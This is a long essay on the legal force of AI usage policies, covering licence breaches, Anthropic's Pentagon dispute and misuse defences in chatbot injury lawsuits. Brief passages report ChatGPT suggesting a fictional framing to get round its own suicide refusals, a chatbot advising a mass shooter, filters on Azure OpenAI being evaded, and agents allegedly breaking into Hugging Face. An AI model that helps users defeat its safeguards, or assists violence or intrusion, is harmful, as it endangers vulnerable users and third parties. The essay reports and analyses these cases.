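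Someone who downloads a model from a file-sharing site without its licence has promised the developer nothing. The developer might still be able to sue under copyright law, because a copyright owner can sue people who copy a work without permission, whether or not they agreed to a contract. But American copyright protects human authorship, and an automated training process produces a model's weights, the numbers in its files. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that weights are mostly not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether the developer has anything to license.

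Even if weights were copyrightable, a developer would struggle to use copyright against most misuse. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that World of Warcraft players who used a program to play the game automatically broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the rule against such programs had nothing to do with copying. The same is true of a rule against generating harassment, so the developer would have to sue for breach of contract. Courts generally award contract damages for the claimant's own loss, and Meta loses no money when a stranger uses Llama to write threats. A court could order that person to stop, but only if Meta knew who it was.

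Meta usually won't know if someone uses its model to write threats. Even when the threats become public, nothing in them reliably shows which model produced them. Meta relies on other people to notice violations and report them by email. Stable Diffusion's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no practical way to do this once the files are on someone else's computer.

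Serious offenders seem to have ignored the restrictions. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, found that users of one dark web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Offenders there favoured open models such as Stable Diffusion. They were already risking prison, so a licence clause was unlikely to stop them.

A licence is more useful against intermediaries, because they can be identified and contacted, and they have lawyers. After someone leaked the first Llama model in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice. GitHub took down a tool for downloading the model, but copies were already circulating.

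### Llama in a military laboratory

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, according to The Japan Times (2024). The researchers wanted it to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues.

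Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbade military use. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) made a breach widely known, but only because the researchers had named Meta's model in their own paper. A laboratory that published nothing would probably have escaped notice.

Meta responded that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also said that one outdated version of an American model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. This was a fair point, since the researchers had used a small model that was more than a year old when the news broke. But if the breach was harmless because the model was weak, the licence was not what prevented harm.

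Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. From then on, the ban applied only to armed forces that Meta had not approved.

Enforcing the ban "remains a challenge", according to a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over ChatBIT or publicly ended anyone's licence. It could have told the researchers to delete the model, but it had no way to check whether they did, and a Chinese court would have been unlikely to enforce an American judgment against a military institute. Meta released Muse Glimmer in 2026 without any use restrictions, which suggests that it no longer considers them essential for every open model, though it may just have wanted more customers.

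### Two limits on the Pentagon

Anthropic had a similar problem with a customer it knew well. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used special versions called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what Anthropic could control. Its policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The judge, Rita Lin, called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it.

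In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The reliability argument resembles Sun's warning about Java and nuclear reactors, because both companies said their product was unfit for a dangerous job. The surveillance argument differs because Anthropic wanted to forbid something that might be legal.

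On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second treats it as indispensable.

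Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws.

The refusal cost Anthropic business. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The actual loss was probably smaller, because this was the company's own estimate in a lawsuit and Lin suspended many of the measures in late March.

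### Two rulings that point in different directions

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. On the day Anthropic received the formal notice, a Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin also held that the 2010 law in her case concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

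The challenge to the designation under the other law, passed in 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The judges said they did not disagree with Lin's reading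 of the narrower law, but the two courts differed about why the government had acted.

The majority and Lin drew different conclusions from an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. The majority thought the question left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

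On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

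### When a safeguard counts as a threat

Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain as protection against lawsuits. The Pentagon was not threatening to sue over something Claude had done, and a company that cared only about legal and financial risk would have signed. Anthropic may have improved its reputation with its staff and the public. But it kept a usage limit when dropping it would have been much cheaper, and few developers have done that with any rule in their policies.

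It is unclear whether the limits protected anyone. While they were in force, Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to respect them because it could not see violations. After the refusal, the Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Any surveillance or autonomous attack that Anthropic wanted to prevent could in principle go ahead with another company's model.

The appeals ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), also creates an awkward incentive. Because a contract term cannot stop a model from working, the majority looked at what Anthropic could do to the model itself. It observed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped tasks for government users more than once. Lin's order describes one such incident, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary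 commercial Claude and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company influences each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely.

By that reasoning, a developer that backs its rules with working safeguards looks riskier to the military than one that has rules without any safeguards to enforce them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to give up both its limits and its means of enforcing them.

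The government has reason to worry that a system might refuse an order halfway through a battle. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to accountable officials, and that a supplier able to alter or withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But this is an argument for not buying Claude, a choice Anthropic never contested and even offered to make easy. The worry also applies to every developer that trains its own models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, one of the majority judges said the Pentagon would still be concerned about the model's unpredictability even without a kill switch, while the government's lawyer emphasised trust and the prospect of "new red lines".

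### Taking abusers to court

A developer can also sue the people who abuse its products. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. They allegedly used access keys stolen from paying customers to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, evaded its filters and resold access. Their customers made thousands of forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

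The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By then, some members of the group had begun blaming one another in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. The suit disrupted the business and exposed some of the people behind it, which account bans alone would not have done. But Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer intrusion and similar wrongs, and the theft of the keys would have been illegal even without a usage policy.

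In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong. CrushAI's apps turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes. Meta accused the company of repeatedly evading its advertising review to promote the apps on Facebook and Instagram, so the suit concerned Meta's rules for advertisers, not the use of its models. The suit also came late, because the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had already counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year. Meta had approved and been paid for advertisements that its own rules prohibited, and better screening would have helped victims sooner than a lawsuit could.

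### When breaking the terms is hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also lets some victims sue. If breaking the terms of service made access unauthorised, a usage policy would have the force of criminal law, and a company could create new crimes by changing its policy.

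In 2008, prosecutors tried to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. They charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped to create a fake MySpace profile that was used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. Lying on a profile broke MySpace's terms, and a jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours. The judge threw out the convictions because the prosecutors' theory would have made criminals of millions of people who had lied online.

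The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a number plate in exchange for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, which covers entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user, because the database was open to him whatever his reason for searching it. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can close part of a computer.

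Breaking a usage policy is probably not hacking in itself, because a ChatGPT subscriber who asks for malware uses the same access as one who asks for a recipe, but returning after a ban could be. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case. The court held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. A ban or a warning letter may therefore give a developer a legal claim that the policy alone would not. WhatsApp, for example, won against the spyware company NSO Group under both computer-crime and contract law.

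AI agents complicate this, because it is not obvious who is accessing the website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop on a user's behalf. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

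According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a customer tells Comet to buy something, the customer, not Perplexity, is accessing Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital rights group that supported this view in court, calls it legally and technically correct. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not focus on whether Perplexity had permission, which had been the usual dispute in cases about automated data collection.

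Amazon can still try other legal claims, and the ruling concerned only a preliminary order. But it leaves websites that ban AI agents with a weaker legal case against the companies that make them, and few shops want to sue their own customers instead. AI developers will also like the idea that an agent's actions belong to the user, but relying on it elsewhere is risky, because the court was interpreting the word "access" in one statute, not deciding who is to blame when an agent injures someone.

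### Safety rules and commercial rules

The few known lawsuits by developers don't fit the idea that usage policies exist mainly to protect the business. If they did, one might expect developers to sue mostly over commercial rules, such as bans on training rival models. When Henderson and Lemley published their paper in late 2024, they found that no model developer had sought damages or a court order for breach of such terms. The prominent suits since then, by Microsoft, Meta and xAI, have mostly concerned sexual images. An exception is xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair, which was about where she could sue.

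These cases are too few to establish a pattern, and safety was probably not the only motive. Microsoft was also defending a paid service against theft. Meta and xAI were under heavy criticism for their part in the problem.

Developers have been reluctant to sue over copying. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Sam Altman said a few days later that OpenAI had no plans to sue. A Chinese defendant could ignore an American judgment, and a trial might expose how OpenAI had gathered its own training data. The claim would also be legally doubtful, partly because developers commonly give users ownership of the output, which makes it awkward to object to how they use it. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare even worse in court than bans on harmful use,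 partly because they restrict competition.

Social networks have been more willing to fight in court over commercial rules, with mixed results. LinkedIn won a $500,000 judgment in 2022 against hiQ, which had collected data from LinkedIn users' public profiles. But in 2024 a federal judge ruled that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts it did not own. An AI developer suing over copied output could face the same objection.

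Lawsuits are a poor guide to which rules developers care about, because closing an account is faster and cheaper than suing. In August 2025, according to *Wired*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, without going to court. OpenAI pursued more than 15,000 accounts involved in a single copying attempt, which suggests that it also takes this rule very seriously. Figures on bans and staff time for each rule would be a better guide to developers' priorities, but the totals that the two companies publish are not broken down that way.

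## "The user broke the rules" as a defence when someone is hurt

Developers seldom sue users for breaking the rules, but they readily cite the rules when sued over an injury. Makers of tyres, ladders and power tools relied on this "misuse defence" long before chatbots existed.

### How far misuse excuses a maker

American judges often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The 1965 edition gives the example of someone who knocks a bottled drink against a radiator to remove the cap. If the bottle breaks and cuts him, the seller is not liable, because the bottle was safe in normal handling.

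In California, where many of the families suing OpenAI have brought their cases, the defence is hard to win. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. When deciding whether a design is defective, jurors can also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way.

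Even illegal misuse can be foreseeable. In 1980 a federal appeals court held Ford liable for a crash in which a driver who had been drinking took a Mercury Cougar past 100 miles an hour and a tyre failed. The tyres were not safe above 85 miles an hour. Ford had marketed the Cougar as a sports car, so it could expect some buyers to drive that fast and should have warned them about the tyres.

When the full defence fails, a California jury can still divide responsibility by percentage, so a claimant who was 70% to blame collects 30% of the damages. The same applies if the careless person has died and the family sues. Jurors judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a teenager's mistake will usually count for less than an adult's.

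### The driver who dropped his phone

A case against Tesla shows how this works when the user plainly broke the rules. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

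Tesla had instructed drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. McGee admitted that he had done neither. His foot had also been on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic cruise control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot by location but let people use it on roads it was not designed for. They also argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the car too much.

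In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $43 million. Tesla's instructions to drivers had probably reduced that share considerably. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct, and McGee's fault did not reduce those. Tesla said it would appeal.

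AI developers are in a similar position to Tesla, because they sell something that encourages people to rely on it but tell them in the small print not to. However, one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a car is more obviously a product than a chatbot is.

### What a warning can do

In 1965 the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts said that a seller who gives a warning may assume people will read and follow it. The 1998 edition dropped that view and says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safer design. Studies of how few people read online terms suggest that this was a sensible change.

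California's jury instructions treat defective design and inadequate warning as separate claims, so even a perfect warning can defeat only the warning claim. Besides applying the test based on consumers' expectations, jurors may weigh the design's risks against its benefits. They consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Once the claimant shows that the design contributed to the harm, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

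Developers may argue that preventing a harmful output wasn't feasible because they don't fully understand how their models produce text. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses some words over others. An engineer can replace a faulty latch, but may not be able to find the part of a model that produced a harmful sentence. This argument has limits, because many safeguards work outside the model. A developer can end a conversation or alert a parent without understanding why the model wrote something.

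Disclaimers did help OpenAI in a different kind of case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an account in which Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could get things wrong, and ChatGPT had replied during the same exchange that it could not open Riehl's link. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl established that the story was false, and he never published it. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor damages, so OpenAI might have won without its disclaimers.

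A disclaimer is more useful in defamation than in most injury cases because defamation depends on how readers understand a statement, and warning them that it may be false changes that understanding. A disclaimer doesn't improve a tyre's grip, and it probably does little for a teenager who has come to depend on a chatbot. The disclaimers also helped OpenAI even though it had no contract with Walters, because they were evidence of what Riehl understood.

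### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam killed himself at 16. In its answer, filed on 25 November and quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

A finding that misuse caused the harm "in whole" would clear OpenAI, and a finding that it did so "in part" would reduce what OpenAI pays. The long list of kinds of misuse is probably a lawyer's precaution. A defendant in California can lose a defence by leaving it out of the answer to the complaint, so lawyers tend to include every defence they might want. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how heavily OpenAI would rely on misuse at trial.

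Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* recounts three rules that OpenAI cited. Users under 18 need a parent's permission, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the third rule, which forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI also pointed to a help page that tells users to check ChatGPT's answers independently before relying on them.

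The rule about parental permission is the weakest of the three. OpenAI had no system at the time for checking that a teenager had permission, and it had reason to expect that some did not. The rule also gives the company little help on causation, because a parent's agreement to homework help would not have made the later conversations safe.

The self-harm rule fits Adam's conduct better, but that conduct is hard to call extraordinary. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, and jurors would have to consider what the company could have expected before he died. But OpenAI had been writing instructions for how its models should respond to suicidal users since at least May 2024.

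OpenAI's best argument about fault is that Adam broke its rule against bypassing safeguards by getting round ChatGPT's refusals. A person who deliberately defeats a safety device usually bears some responsibility for what follows. But the *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested it could answer if the request were for a story. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". If the newspaper's account is right, jurors may doubt that Adam bypassed the safeguards.

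OpenAI's argument about causation does not depend on its rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

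The history of suicidal thoughts could matter a great deal to a jury. It would not clear OpenAI by itself, because in California a defect only has to be a substantial factor in the harm. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that it had a safeguard and that it worked to some extent. They also suggest that ChatGPT detected signs of danger more than 100 times and that the conversations still continued.

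### What the family says OpenAI knew

The Raines allege that OpenAI saw the danger, weakened its protections and kept the service running, but no court has tested these claims. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number flagged each week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, when he died. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

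They also allege that OpenAI changed its instructions to ChatGPT twice. In 2022 the model was supposed to refuse outright when someone asked about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to give such users room to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

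Replacing a flat refusal with a sympathetic conversation was not obviously a mistake. Someone in despair may need to keep talking, and OpenAI also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The February change may not have caused the rise in Adam's use, since his condition was getting worse over the same months. The more damaging allegation is that OpenAI told the model to stay in these conversations without making sure it behaved safely in them.

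Some evidence supports that allegation. Edelson PC cites the document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, which suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in those tests, but only 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with longer conversations. A person who confides in a chatbot for months is having a long conversation, so testing only single questions would have missed the problem where it was most likely to arise.

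The family's lawyers use copyright to argue that a safer design was feasible. ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of books, and it once refused to make Adam an image of a public figure because the request broke OpenAI's content policy. If OpenAI could stop those requests, they argue, it could have stopped conversations about suicide. The comparison is only partly fair, because a request for a whole book is easier to recognise than a suicidal intention, and refusing it harms nobody. But by the lawyers' account, OpenAI's software had already recognised Adam's distress many times, so the difficulty of recognising it would not explain why nothing happened next.

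### Many lawsuits and no ruling on misuse

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued in February, calls for one judge to handle the Raines' case and 11 others against OpenAI from around the state, together known as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the arrangement and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until that judge was in place and barred further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime.

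More families have sued since. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three new suits in San Francisco on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI two days earlier. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. No judge appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in these cases.

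OpenAI may also try to keep product liability law out of the families' lawsuits. The National Law Review points out that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims, which don't require them to prove carelessness. They could still sue for negligence, and the arguments about foreseeability and shared fault would remain.

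A federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

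The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. A *Politico* writer's description of the ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", noted by George Mason University (2026), was therefore premature. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered how much blame a 14-year-old should bear for how he used the app.

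### Victims who never used the chatbot

A developer can't accuse victims of misusing a product they never used. One of the 12 coordinated cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions about her. A related suit over the two deaths is in federal court. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in April that the state cases were not a reason to dismiss or pause it. He found the federal claims too different from the state ones, partly because the federal claims involved violence against another person as well as suicide.

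In these cases, the developer blames the user for a crime against someone else. OpenAI faces one in Florida, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on his choice of weapon and on where and when he would find the most victims. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and the company denied wrongdoing. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August.

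In September OpenAI asked the federal court to throw out Joshi's case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

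The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of foresight. Joshi said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She means that somebody was bound to use ChatGPT to plan an attack, while OpenAI means that it did not know this particular man would. Joshi's kind of foresight may be enough for a claim about bad design, since a maker has to consider what its customers as a group are likely to do. A duty to warn the police or the victims would normally require much more specific knowledge.

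American law also distinguishes between failing to stop a criminal and helping one. A company generally has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. Joshi would have a hard case if ChatGPT had merely received the gunman's messages, but prosecutors say it gave him useful advice, so she can argue that OpenAI's product contributed to the attack. OpenAI can still answer that the advice made no difference or that the gunman could have found it elsewhere.

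If Joshi wins, Florida's rules on shared fault could let a developer save more money by blaming a careless user than by blaming a murderer. McGee was careless, so the Miami jury could put two-thirds of the blame on him and reduce Tesla's share of the compensation. But in 1997 the Florida Supreme Court held that businesses accused of negligently exposing a man to a shooting in a shop's car park could not reduce their liability by blaming the gunman. The state legislature has since changed this rule for property owners, but the change doesn't cover OpenAI.

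### How a rule can count against its author

A developer that cites its usage policy shows the jury that it named the danger in advance, so OpenAI's ban on self-harm is hard to reconcile with the phrase "unforeseeable use". The policy helps OpenAI in a dispute over how to divide the blame, but hurts it in a dispute over whether the company should have designed its product with the risk in mind.

Having no rules wouldn't necessarily make developers safer, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. By 2025, a reasonable chatbot developer would have heard of suicides linked to chatbots, since newspapers had reported one in Belgium two years earlier and Garcia's lawsuit was well known. Deleting the ban would have removed only one of many pieces of evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

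Detection is riskier for the developer, because it can show that the company knew about a particular user. OpenAI can say that it knew nothing of the plan for the Florida attack, but it had flagged, reviewed and banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account. The Raines' case falls between the two, because software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but the family's lawyers do not say that any employee read them. Courts have yet to settle whether a classifier's score counts as knowledge on the company's part.

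A company that ignores flags on a user's activity could face large punitive damages. To win them in California, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of people's safety can count as malice. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must also connect that conduct to an officer, director or senior manager. A flag that nobody saw probably would not be enough, but evidence that executives knew how many flags the company ignored might be.

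A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should monitor less, since it can't be blamed for ignoring a warning it never received. That would be bad for users and possibly for the company. Jurors can find that a careful developer would have monitored for danger, particularly if it had already built the software to do so, and a developer that catches danger early may prevent the injury that leads to the lawsuit. Still, the incentive to monitor less is real, and it is strongest for a company that expects to detect many dangers and act on few of them.

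Evidence law gives some protection to companies that improve their safeguards after an accident. Federal courts do not let claimants use later precautions to prove that the earlier product was defective or the maker careless, because makers might otherwise hesitate to fix things. California has the same rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court refused in 1974 to extend it to strict product liability. If their strict liability claims reach a jury, the Raines might therefore be able to cite the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after Adam's death as evidence that the company could have introduced them sooner.

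Developers can't use the misuse defence when no user broke the rules. In November 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California had sued OpenAI over an attack in which the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Since January 2026, California law has also barred developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although they may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault.

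## The same defence in social media, software and copyright cases

Technology companies blamed users for breaking their rules long before chatbots existed. In one of the earliest cases, against the online service Prodigy, the rules hurt the company more than they helped it.

### Prodigy and the risk of looking

In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on Prodigy's financial bulletin board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage on Long Island, had committed fraud in a share offering. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for defamation. Prodigy had promoted itself as a family-friendly service. It published content guidelines, screened messages for offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for its users' posts as a newspaper is for its letters page. Four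 years earlier, a federal court had dismissed a similar claim against CompuServe, which had not reviewed the material in question. (Stratton Oakmont's founder, Jordan Belfort, later went to prison for fraud.)

Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far too many for its staff to read, and the company could be liable for a post that nobody there had noticed. A cautious service could check every post or none, and it could only afford to check none.

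Congress reversed this result in 1996 with Section 230, which also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity for a user's post even after someone complains about it. The court reasoned that if knowing about a post made a service liable for it, any investigation would add to its legal risk, so services would investigate less.

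Section 230 also protects services that don't enforce their own rules. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Grindr's terms forbade impersonation, but Herrick said that about 100 complaints had produced little more than automated replies. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit, mostly because of Section 230. Grindr didn't need its rule as a defence, and the court didn't hold it liable for failing to enforce that rule.

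AI developers have a similar incentive to monitor less, and Section 230 may not protect them. But Prodigy was liable for a post it had probably never seen, because it moderated other posts, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain that OpenAI's staff reviewed the killer's account and decided not to call the police. A court could hold a company responsible for how it handled what its reviewers saw without holding it responsible for everything they missed.

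### From users' posts to the product's design

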